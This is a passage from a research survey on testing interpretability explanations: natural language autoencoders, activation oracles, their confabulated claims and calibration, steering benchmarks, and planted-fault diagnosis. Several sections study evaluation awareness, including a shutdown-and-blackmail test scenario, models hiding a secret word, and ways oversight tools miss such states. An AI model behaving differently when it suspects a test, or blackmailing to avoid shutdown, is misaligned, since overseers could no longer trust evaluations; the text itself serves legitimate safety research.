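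Bauer and colleagues also found that scoring an oracle only on its yes-or-no answers can make it look useless. The original oracle tended to answer "no" whatever the question, and its accuracy at detecting sycophancy was 50%, no better than random guessing. But it gave "yes" a higher probability when the target was being sycophantic. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, was 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

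The oracle also did better with more activations. When it explained why a model was about to change course, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. It needed about 20 activations to match a model that read the text, so comparing the two using a single activation would have been unfair to the oracle.

The improved oracle scored 0.435 on AObench, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.244 for one built with the original recipe. The largest single gain came from better training questions. A language model split the target model's reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second half that were hard to answer from the text of the first half.

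The strictest control would be a model trained the same way as the oracle but given the text as input. Bauer and colleagues tried this control once, early in the project, and it did about as well as the oracle. They don't regard that run as strong evidence, but anyone who wants to show that an oracle beats reading the transcript should repeat the experiment properly.

### Checking single claims

Even when a description draws on the activation, many of its details may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split NLA descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the input text. Claims about themes were true most often, followed by claims about names, then specific details such as quotations. One NLA description said that a text about Korean historical records mentioned the chronicle *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The chronicle fitted the subject, but the text didn't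 mention it.

They also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text. Claims that appeared in several descriptions were more likely to be true, so they trust repeated themes more than isolated details. This is sensible, but agreement among these descriptions is weaker evidence than agreement among independent reports, because the same verbaliser writes them all and neighbouring activations have a lot in common.

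If false claims don't help the reconstructor, training should gradually remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much claims help by deleting them one at a time. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four NLAs from Anthropic's release for open models and found that the input text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the NLAs' claims. When they trained their own NLAs on three open models, this share rose as the FVE improved. One text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA correctly conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name, but gave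 the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

An unsupported claim can still be true. If an NLA correctly reports that the model suspects a trick, and the text doesn't mention one, this check would presumably count the claim as unsupported. So it doesn't follow that nine tenths of what an NLA produces is wrong. The descriptions also contained enough information for a judge using them alone to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

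Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on what the reward measures. The reconstructor has to give a single estimate, and its best choice depends only on the average of all the activations that fit the description. With activations scaled to length 1 and this average written as μ:

lowest possible expected loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to east or west is informative. But east and west average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the lowest expected loss is 2 with or without this information, and the loss does not reward the verbaliser for including it.

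Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, a description that rules out north now helps the reconstructor, and the verbaliser gets credit for it. Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those from ordinary NLAs that Lek and colleagues trained, and fewer of their claims were unsupported or contradicted. The share of such claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, which is still most of the claims.

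A more direct fix is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing had a judge do this during the last 50 rounds of training, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims against the text, so a better score wouldn't show that the claims about the model's thinking had also improved, and readers might just find those claims easier to believe.

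### Confidence and blind spots in activation oracles

An oracle answers a question whether or not it has found anything, so its answers need some measure of confidence. A score is calibrated if, for example, the answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting such a score in the secret-word game, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The ranges cover four oracles:

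| Source of the confidence score | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high", from five labels | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
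| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.92 to 0.96 |

Evaluations have to report AUROC alongside the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC here measures how well the confidence scores separate the oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. If an oracle is right 40% of the time, a method that always reports 40% confidence has no gap but is useless for choosing between answers.

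An oracle's stated confidence is not a reliable sign that its answer is right. In two samples where the secret word was "blue", one oracle answered correctly once and incorrectly once, and reported 100% confidence both times. Agreement among repeated answers was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

Scoring a list of candidate words works best and also makes the oracles more accurate. They named the right word 22% to 43% of the time when they wrote freely, and 53% to 65% of the time when they had to choose from the list. Most of the wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no list of candidates, so resampling is the safest option, though it can discard most of the answers. When Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19%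 of the cases were left.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question changed the scores by about 10%. A question can also lead the oracle to make up an answer. If an auditor asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess yes. An NLA that mentions Russian hasn't been given this hint, because it isn't asked a question.

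An oracle can also fail to report something that is there. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from target models that were hiding a word. An oracle trained on the ordinary model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on targets hiding a different word and only 35% for those trained on a target hiding the same word. The researchers had expected each oracle to specialize in its own target. These figures are for targets that give hints; with targets trained to refuse, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

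A simple classifier could still detect the word inside the failing oracles, but they had learned not to output it, perhaps because it was in the background of every training example and mentioning it never helped. An oracle's failure to find a secret is therefore poor evidence that a model has none, especially if the oracle learned from the model being tested. A tester should plant a known secret in a similar model and check that an oracle trained in the same way can find it.

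### Does good reconstruction make a description faithful?

An NLA's FVE measures how much of the activation the reconstructor can recover from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that recovering the activation is no evidence that the description is right about what the activation does.

Their example is a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". An NLA might describe it with those words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state and may be enough to reconstruct it. If so, deleting the claim about bad news would not make the reconstruction worse. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would matter only if the new words changed the reconstruction. Because the score depends on how close the reconstruction is to the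 original state, a false claim can score as well as a true one.

They contrast this with an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas seemed to lead the model to "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the answer became "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part, the answer would have stayed the same, and the explanation would have been refuted. No value of the FVE can refute an NLA's claim about an internal state's role in this way.

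The argument is correct about the score, and there is some evidence that the problem occurs in practice. Chalnev, who independently developed a method similar to NLAs, could use a description to pick the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle was working, rather than that the descriptions were good. Bazzani and Mossing found that NLA descriptions became worse later in training at conveying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction kept improving.

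Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested individual claims by changing each one to a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction got worse. On a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, reconstruction from the descriptions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference when changed. Rewording the descriptions hardly affected the score, while masking their content words lowered it drastically. The reconstructor seems to rely on a description's general subject rather than its details.

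The 2% is a lower bound because the method is not very sensitive. In a related check, it detected only 28% of the time a topic that was certainly in the activation. Many of the details may also have been missing from the activations, in which case the verbaliser made them up.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on invented stories and marketplace scenes in which every fact was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes. For instance, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever a story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn that "mirror" means a lamp. The reconstruction would then be good even though the description was false. To detect this, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not been trained on the verbaliser's output. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while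 true claims still affected it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their own NLAs. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the FVE dropped only slightly. This makes a code based on odd wording or order unlikely. These changes wouldn't necessarily reveal a code like the one in the example, because the French word for "mirror" has the same meaning. Swapping the reconstructor is a better test for that kind of code.

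As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the target model to keep certain facts easy to read with a simple classifier, then checking the NLA's claims against that classifier. In a model with 160 million parameters, the classifier ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.82 without the special training. The AUROC was still 0.95 when an adversary chose false claims that left the reconstruction score almost unchanged. The method covers only facts that the developer picked in advance, and it can show that the model stores a fact but not whether the model uses it.

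Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They state that nothing in the training objective ties a description to the meaning of the activation, and that the verbaliser may infer things the activation doesn't contain. They expect that private codes would probably appear with enough training. Their main answer is to treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 reported its own answer to a sum instead of the one from a rigged tool, the NLA's description suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand. A separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

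Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are missing where people most want to use NLAs, because a real model with a hidden goal doesn't come with a record of it. That seems a little too pessimistic, since they also suggest a partial solution, which is to edit the claim about a state's role and steer the model with the edit, as a later section describes. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the tester can see whether the model behaves as the claim implies. They also recommend reporting claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and marking the claims about its role as hypotheses until they pass a test like this.

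### Evaluation awareness, where nobody can see the truth

Developers worry that a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. One of Anthropic's tests gives Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.6 declined in one run, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", and there is no record of the model's beliefs to check this against.

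Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should make the belief stronger or weaker and checked whether the NLA's output changed accordingly. For each transcript, they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the transcript as aware if a grader flagged any of them. The grader agreed with people on 97% of 186 descriptions. But because one flag was enough, a grader that wrongly flagged one description in a thousand would still flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

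They tried three manipulations:

- They compared tests with real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested.
- They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, with a direction from matched prompts that did and didn't announce a test. The measure rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations they sampled.
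- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry exam question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results are good evidence that the NLA picks up something in the model that varies with whether the model is being tested, but they don't show how strong any such belief is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a measure of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is being tested 20% of the time, and they recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

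The NLA measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the measure detected that suspicion. This is partly because the 50 tokens were a small sample of responses thousands of tokens long. But the NLA's descriptions didn't mention the suspicion even right next to the words in which the model voiced it, where the experiment came closest to having a known answer to check them against.

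Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but question whether it is a belief. The model might only be representing that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark, without believing that it is being tested. Such a representation would also appear more often in evaluations, and less often when someone makes the prompts realistic. Some of the flagged phrases fit this reading well, such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a well-known coding benchmark.

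The steering result also leaves open whether the idea of a test was in the activations before steering added it. Finding the idea in the descriptions afterward shows only that the NLA can detect it when it is present.

Alternatively, the verbaliser may draw the conclusion itself. If the activation contains only the exam format, the verbaliser may have learned that such questions usually come from benchmarks, and so write that this is an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely for an NLA, which sees one activation, than for a model that answers a follow-up question and can see the whole transcript. They call this speculation, and Li and colleagues found explainers that used their own knowledge, which is a reason to doubt it.

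To separate these readings, a tester would need cases in which the prompt's format does not match the model's belief about whether it is being tested. For example, developers could train a model to treat an arbitrary sign, such as a certain date in the prompt, as proof of a test. If the NLA mentioned a test when a casual conversation included that date, but not when the same conversation included another date, neither the format nor the verbaliser's general knowledge could explain the difference. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a purpose-built model and asks an activation oracle whether the model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It presents the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the last option, and compares the probabilities of the two words. Success with a planted belief would not fully show that the method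 works for beliefs that arise without such training, which may be fainter and harder to read.

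## Testing whether an explanation lets someone change the behaviour

In a controllability test, the reader acts on an explanation, for example by writing a new prompt, choosing a steering direction or editing the weights, and an evaluator scores what the model does afterwards.

Researchers also steer models to check labels. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) wanted evidence that a concept is reliably present when a feature is active, and that changing the feature has a relevant effect on behaviour, before trusting the feature's label in Claude 3 Sonnet. Like the intervention test of neuron labels, steering tests whether the component affects the model's behaviour. Controllability is more demanding, because someone must choose the effect beforehand and the rest of the model has to keep working.

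### How to run the test

Suppose the bank wants its loan model to treat young and older applicants alike, and has an explanation of why it doesn't. The test has five steps:

1. Fix the intended change before anyone reads the explanation. For example, refusal rates for applicants who differ only in age should end up within 2 percentage points of each other. Also list what should stay the same, such as decisions about people deep in debt, and how much accuracy the model may lose.
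2. Give the reader the explanation and ask for an action. The reader must not try actions out on the test inputs, because trial and error can succeed without any explanation.
3. Choose the strength of the action, such as the α of a steering direction, on a separate set of inputs.
4. On new inputs, measure the intended effect, the side effects and the loss of ability, at several strengths.
5. Repeat the test with each baseline, allowing the same number of attempts and the same tuning.

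*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows why the limits should be set before testing. Vitenko wanted to shorten a model's reasoning on maths problems, and decided in advance that accuracy could fall by at most 2 percentage points, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that limit. On one test set, a half-strength version lost only 1.62 points but failed because the interval reached down to −3.00. Without the rule, this result could easily have been called a success.

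Tests also need to report side effects alongside the intended effect. Anthropic found that moderate feature steering hardly lowered a model's score on a general benchmark. But Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that the score may have barely changed because the features had little influence on the model.

When the readers are people, both groups should work with the same model. *DimSteer* (2026) does this in a study of 16 people, who revise texts either with sliders for automatically discovered qualities of style or by typing instructions. Participants report their sense of control, among other things. These reports are useful, but they can't replace scoring the texts, since Hong and Roth's participants became much more confident after reading explanations that barely improved their predictions.

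### What each baseline shows

One baseline is to ask the model for the change in a plain prompt. This requires no explanation and no access to the model's activations, so comparing against it shows whether using the explanation is worth the extra effort. The baseline is hard to beat because developers train models to follow instructions.

Steering with a random direction tests whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which tests whether a direction controls the language a model writes in, scales its random directions to the length of the real one. A random direction contains almost nothing of the real one, because the two are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√2048, or 0.02.

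A random direction is a fairly easy control to pass because it has no meaning. A stricter control is a mismatched explanation, which has the same style and length but describes another feature or another model. If the reader does equally well with it, their success must have come from their own knowledge. For example, a bank employee who knows only the goal could write "ignore the applicant's age" without having read anything about the model.

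A tester can check whether the same control was available without an explanation by steering the model with a direction learned from examples. The simplest such direction is the difference between the model's average activations on contrasting texts, but computing it requires labelled examples, which the tester may not have.

The credit an explanation deserves depends on the comparison:

credit = effect with the explanation − effect with the baseline, at the same permitted loss of ability

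If an action based on the real explanation narrows the gap between age groups by 20 points and one based on a mismatched explanation narrows it by 15, the real explanation gets credit for 5 points. If a plain prompt narrows the gap by 25 points, the bank should use the prompt, even though the explanation contributed those 5 points.

### AxBench

The best-known comparison is by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*. They took 500 concepts at each of four layers from published labels of features in two Gemma 2 models, and tried to make the models bring each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept, whether it was related to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

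overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5 overall, and a zero on any question makes the overall score zero. A fluent essay on the Golden Gate Bridge therefore scores zero if the user asked for a recipe. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, picked the one that scored best on five of ten instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

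They also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The table gives averages over both models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
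| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting easily did best, but the gap between the detection and steering columns matters more for testing explanations. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Choosing features by how well they detect the concept, instead of by their labels, greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A label can therefore correctly describe when a feature is active without helping anyone change the output.

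Prompting's success is not evidence that the labels are true, because the prompt uses only the label's words. "The Golden Gate Bridge" would work just as well if someone had attached it to the wrong feature. The feature's own score does depend on the label, but a low score can have several causes. The label may be wrong, or it may correctly describe the feature's inputs while the feature has little effect on the output. Wu and colleagues partly blame the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss broader ideas.

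### Features that respond and features that act

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the main problem is choosing the wrong features. For each feature they list the 20 tokens that its direction most promotes, found in the same way as in VocabProj, and calculate two scores from the list:

input score = top-activating tokens that are on the list ÷ all top-activating tokens

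output score = P(feature amplified) − P(feature unchanged)

P is roughly the model's next-word probability for whichever listed token it ranks highest. The exact value is that probability multiplied by (1 − rank/vocabulary size). The output score needs very little computation because the prompt is neutral ("In my experience,").

One feature is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Applied at medium strength, it led the model to write a sentence about a teacher. At high strength, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, for hair, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it made the model write about a girl in a crowd with messy hair. Features rarely score high on both measures, and those that act on the output are mostly in later layers.

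Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered texts from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. This result is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether a feature promotes those tokens. AxBench is a better test because its judge checks for the labelled concept. On the larger Gemma model, features with an output score of at least 0.1 scored 0.546 at one layer and 0.470 at another, compared with the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues had reported for those layers.

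Selection accounts for only part of this improvement. Without any filter, Arad and colleagues' own setup scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selecting features multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The filter also removes the concepts whose features do badly, while the prompting score of about 1.07 covers all 500 concepts. Selection by output score clearly helps, but a benchmark should also report how many of the requested concepts still have a usable feature.

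Better labels may help as much. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) took their labels from users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". For each tag, they chose the features whose activity best matched it. On several of the forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA, though worse than prompting. Dropping the output score from their selection made only a modest difference. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' explanation, but common topics with simple names may just be easier to steer towards, and prompting also scored higher with the new labels.

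A feature can also act on more than its label covers. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature in Llama 3.1 labelled "references to coffee", which is also active on "coffin". When they suppressed it strongly, the model continued a sentence about a funeral with words like "casket" instead of "coffin". Suppressing a feature labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also suppressed the word "exposure" in the context of photography. Tests for side effects should therefore include words that resemble the target in spelling as well as in meaning.

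Sometimes a feature works as its label suggests. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives an example in which a model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. One of the most active features was for Chinese, and suppressing it restored the English answer. This illustrates well how an explanation can give control, but it is a single chosen example with no comparison to other features.

### What steering costs

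*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ability a model loses under automatic feature steering. It tested Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. The user describes a behaviour in words, and the tool generates examples with and without it, finds features that distinguish the two sets and chooses how strongly to apply each feature. The study applied 14 styles, such as humorous or diplomatic, to two Llama models while they answered 171 exam questions. Judges scored the behaviour on a scale up to 5.

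| Method | Behaviour, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Behaviour, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for a style | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed the style more than prompting did, but accuracy was 20 percentage points lower than with prompting for the smaller model and 13.5 points lower for the larger one. The smaller model's coherence also fell from 4.62 to 2.24 out of 5, and it answered only 32% of questions correctly when steered to be humorous.

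Sprejer and colleagues correctly conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance, although the prompt hardly changed the larger model's style. Auto Steer also sets its own steering strengths, so a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less. A benchmark that varied the strength could compare the methods at equal accuracy.

Steering seems to work worst when the request is exact. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built steering directions from pairs of prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase. They then steered three models without giving them the instruction. The best steering method for each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% for prompting. No steering method made any model end its answer with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!"

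These results also show that a test has to cover the whole task. One steering method made Qwen3-8B choose the right first step, such as asking the user for a missing detail before using a tool, slightly more often than prompting did. But the model then completed the next step in only 16% of cases, compared with 25% for prompting. One method shortened Llama's reasoning by 19% but lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%. A prompt shortened the reasoning by 30% and lowered accuracy only to 47.2%.

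Prompting doesn't always change behaviour more than steering does. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, but was 40 to 60 points worse at making the model play particular people or professions, such as Marie Curie or a doctor. Prompting a model to make things up may work badly because developers train models not to.

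The effect may also fade within one answer. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes models that start to answer wrongly under steering, then correct themselves partway through. The same models didn't correct themselves in about 2,500 trials each without steering, so the steering probably caused the corrections. A tester who scores only the opening sentences would miss them.

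### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

An NLA offers a more direct route from explanation to action, because its second model can turn an edited description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.6 and a rhyming couplet that starts "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's usual second line is about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model has written any of that line, the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then did the following:

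1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They gave the original and edited descriptions to the reconstructor, which produced an activation from each.
3. They subtracted the first activation from the second to get a direction, Δ.
4. They added Δ to the model's real activation h, at the line break only:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 1, the added vector is as long as the activation. Using the difference has an advantage over inserting the new activation, because many of the reconstructor's errors should be the same for both descriptions and so cancel out.

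With a high enough α, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "a ferocious mouse". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imprecise. They wanted to show that the descriptions have a causal connection to the output, not to beat other steering methods.

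The result is weaker evidence of control than it sounds, because the edit changed the ending but not the rest of the plan. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so even a successful edit tends to spoil the rhyming couplet requested in the prompt.

Šekrst and Geld question whether such edits reveal a model's beliefs. They discuss another experiment from the same paper, in which changing "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized" in the description changed the model's choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this as evidence that the description had revealed what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the difference between the two activations contains the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the model's internal state affects its choice, but not that the state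 is a belief. The state could equally represent the task's instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

The objection also applies to the rabbit example. Adding a direction that contains "mouse" might make the model write about mice whether or not it had planned to mention a rabbit. Comparing the result with that of a random direction can't rule this out, because a random direction doesn't steer the model towards any particular subject.

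A mismatched description would be a better control. The tester could replace "rabbit" with "parrot" throughout the original description and build the direction from "parrot" to "mouse". If this produced as many mice as the original edit, the original edit's success would not be evidence for the claim about a rabbit.

Another option is to remove the rabbit without adding anything. If d is a direction of length 1 for the rabbit plan and μ is the average activation, the tester can set the activation's component along d to its average value:

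h → h − ((h − μ) · d)d

*Steering the Language Axis* uses this formula to remove a language. If the model was relying on the plan, it should now produce a different ending, perhaps "habit". That result would be harder to explain as the effect of an added instruction, because the change removes content.

If the edit works like an instruction, that may not matter to someone who only wants control. But the obvious baseline would then be to give the model the instruction directly, and asking for a poem about a mouse is much easier than training an NLA.

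### The same kind of edit against more baselines

Vitenko used NLA edits for a practical purpose and compared them with several alternatives. The target model, Qwen3-1.7B, often interrupts its own reasoning with "Wait" and checks work that was already right. Vitenko took descriptions from 35 points in one solution where the model was about to do this, and replaced the last paragraph of each, which predicts what comes next, with one predicting that the solution continues. The average difference became a single direction, which Vitenko added at paragraph breaks in other problems. These are the results on 500 maths problems:

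| Method | Reduction in length | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from edited descriptions | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Direction learned from examples | 20.1% | −1.45 |
| Prompt asking for a concise solution | 23.9% | −1.75 |
| Three random directions of the same length | −7.6% to −5.2% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

The random directions made the solutions longer, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why the other methods made them shorter. The edited descriptions shortened the reasoning most but also reduced accuracy most. On an easier set of 1,319 problems, they shortened the reasoning by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points, while the prompt shortened it by 34.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. On competition problems, the steered model's accuracy fell by 7 points.

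A single edit also had roughly the effect its text described. Before an ordinary paragraph, the model started to doubt itself 8.8% of the time. An edit predicting doubt raised this to 35.1%, compared with 6.5% for a random direction. Vitenko kept the strength low for this test because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, which would have hidden any effect of the text's meaning.

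However, the direction Vitenko made by averaging the doubt edits did not reliably add doubt. Reversing the direction for continuing did add doubt reliably, and at a quarter of full strength it almost doubled the number of doubting paragraphs. Someone choosing a direction to add doubt based on the words used to build it would have picked the wrong one.

Vitenko also acknowledges that the experiment lacks the most relevant baseline. The reconstructor might produce a similar direction from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing, that don't describe a real activation. Until someone tests this, the experiment shows that the reconstructor is useful for steering, but doesn't show that the NLA's explanations are.

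### Control and truth can come apart

An explanation can give control even if it is false. In an example from Vitenko's experiment, the NLA's description quotes a sentence that is not in the model's solution. The false quotation appears in both the original and the edited text, so subtracting one text's activation from the other's should remove most of the quotation's influence.

The problem is more serious when an explanation's central claim is false, such as the claim that the loan model refuses applicants because of their time in the job. Suppose an engineer believes this, builds a direction from applications with short and long service, and steers the model towards long service. People with long service are usually older, so the direction also represents age, and the model starts approving young applicants. The engineer gets the intended change and will probably think the explanation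 was right.

The engineer would discover the mistake by rebuilding the direction from pairs of applicants of the same age. Steering with the new direction should then have little effect, because time in the job was never the reason.

A true explanation can also fail to give control. Bazzani and Mossing built steering directions for dozens of concepts, each from 64 pairs of passages. They had to leave out xylophones because the direction built this way didn't make Qwen talk about them, even though the model can read and write about xylophones.

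In a similar result from Vitenko, a simple classifier could predict from the model's activations, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the model was about to make a check that would correct a wrong answer. Vitenko used the classifier to switch off the steering before those checks, hoping to preserve them. But accuracy was no better than when the steering skipped the same share of paragraph breaks at random, and the reasoning was longer.

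Whether an explanation lets a reader change the model's behaviour also depends on who the reader is. "The model refused because you are young" is true of the loan model and might help an engineer who can change its weights, but the applicant can't act on it. Researchers who report a controllability score therefore have to state which actions were open to the reader, since the same explanation could score well if the reader has access to the activations and zero otherwise.

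## Finding faults that were planted on purpose

An engineer can correct the loan model's decisions while believing a false explanation of them, and would still pass a controllability test. The engineer would fail a test of error diagnosis, which requires naming the fault and its cause. The tester therefore has to know both beforehand, and the easiest way to do that is to plant the fault.

A prediction benchmark can use any model whose answers the tester can record. A benchmark for error diagnosis needs models with known faults, readers who don't know what the faults are, and a score for naming them. Building and running one takes five steps:

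1. Choose the faults and write down the correct diagnosis of each, including how precise the reader has to be. For the loan model, "it refuses applicants because they are young" is right and "it refuses people who are new to their jobs" is wrong. "It treats some people unfairly" is true but too vague to help anyone fix it.
2. Train each fault into a copy of the model, and keep some copies without faults.
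3. Confirm that the faulty copies behave differently from the sound ones. If the planting failed, a reader who finds nothing is right.
4. Give readers different tools but the same amount of time. One group gets no explanations.
5. Grade the answers against the correct diagnoses, and count how often readers report faults in the sound copies.

### Early tests on image classifiers

The method comes from research on image classifiers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using pictures in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they removed the animals, the network still sorted 97% of the backgrounds correctly, so it had learned to use them. Heat maps correctly highlighted the background. But they did not help find another planted fault, wrong labels on 10% of the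 training pictures, because the heat maps for mislabelled pictures looked much the same as those for the same pictures with the right labels.

Fifty-four people then used heat maps to decide whether a company should sell such classifiers. Most noticed that the maps for the background model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but they didn't firmly reject the model. They did reject the model trained on mislabelled data, mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

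The researchers in that study knew where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested readers who didn't. In one case they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of a single age group, the pre-puberty one, so that a network could recognise the group by the tag. Before testing any explanations, they measured how much each network relied on the tag:

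spurious score = P(network chooses the tagged group with the tag | it chose another group without the tag)

A network counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1. This is a good way to do the third step because it relies only on the network's behaviour.

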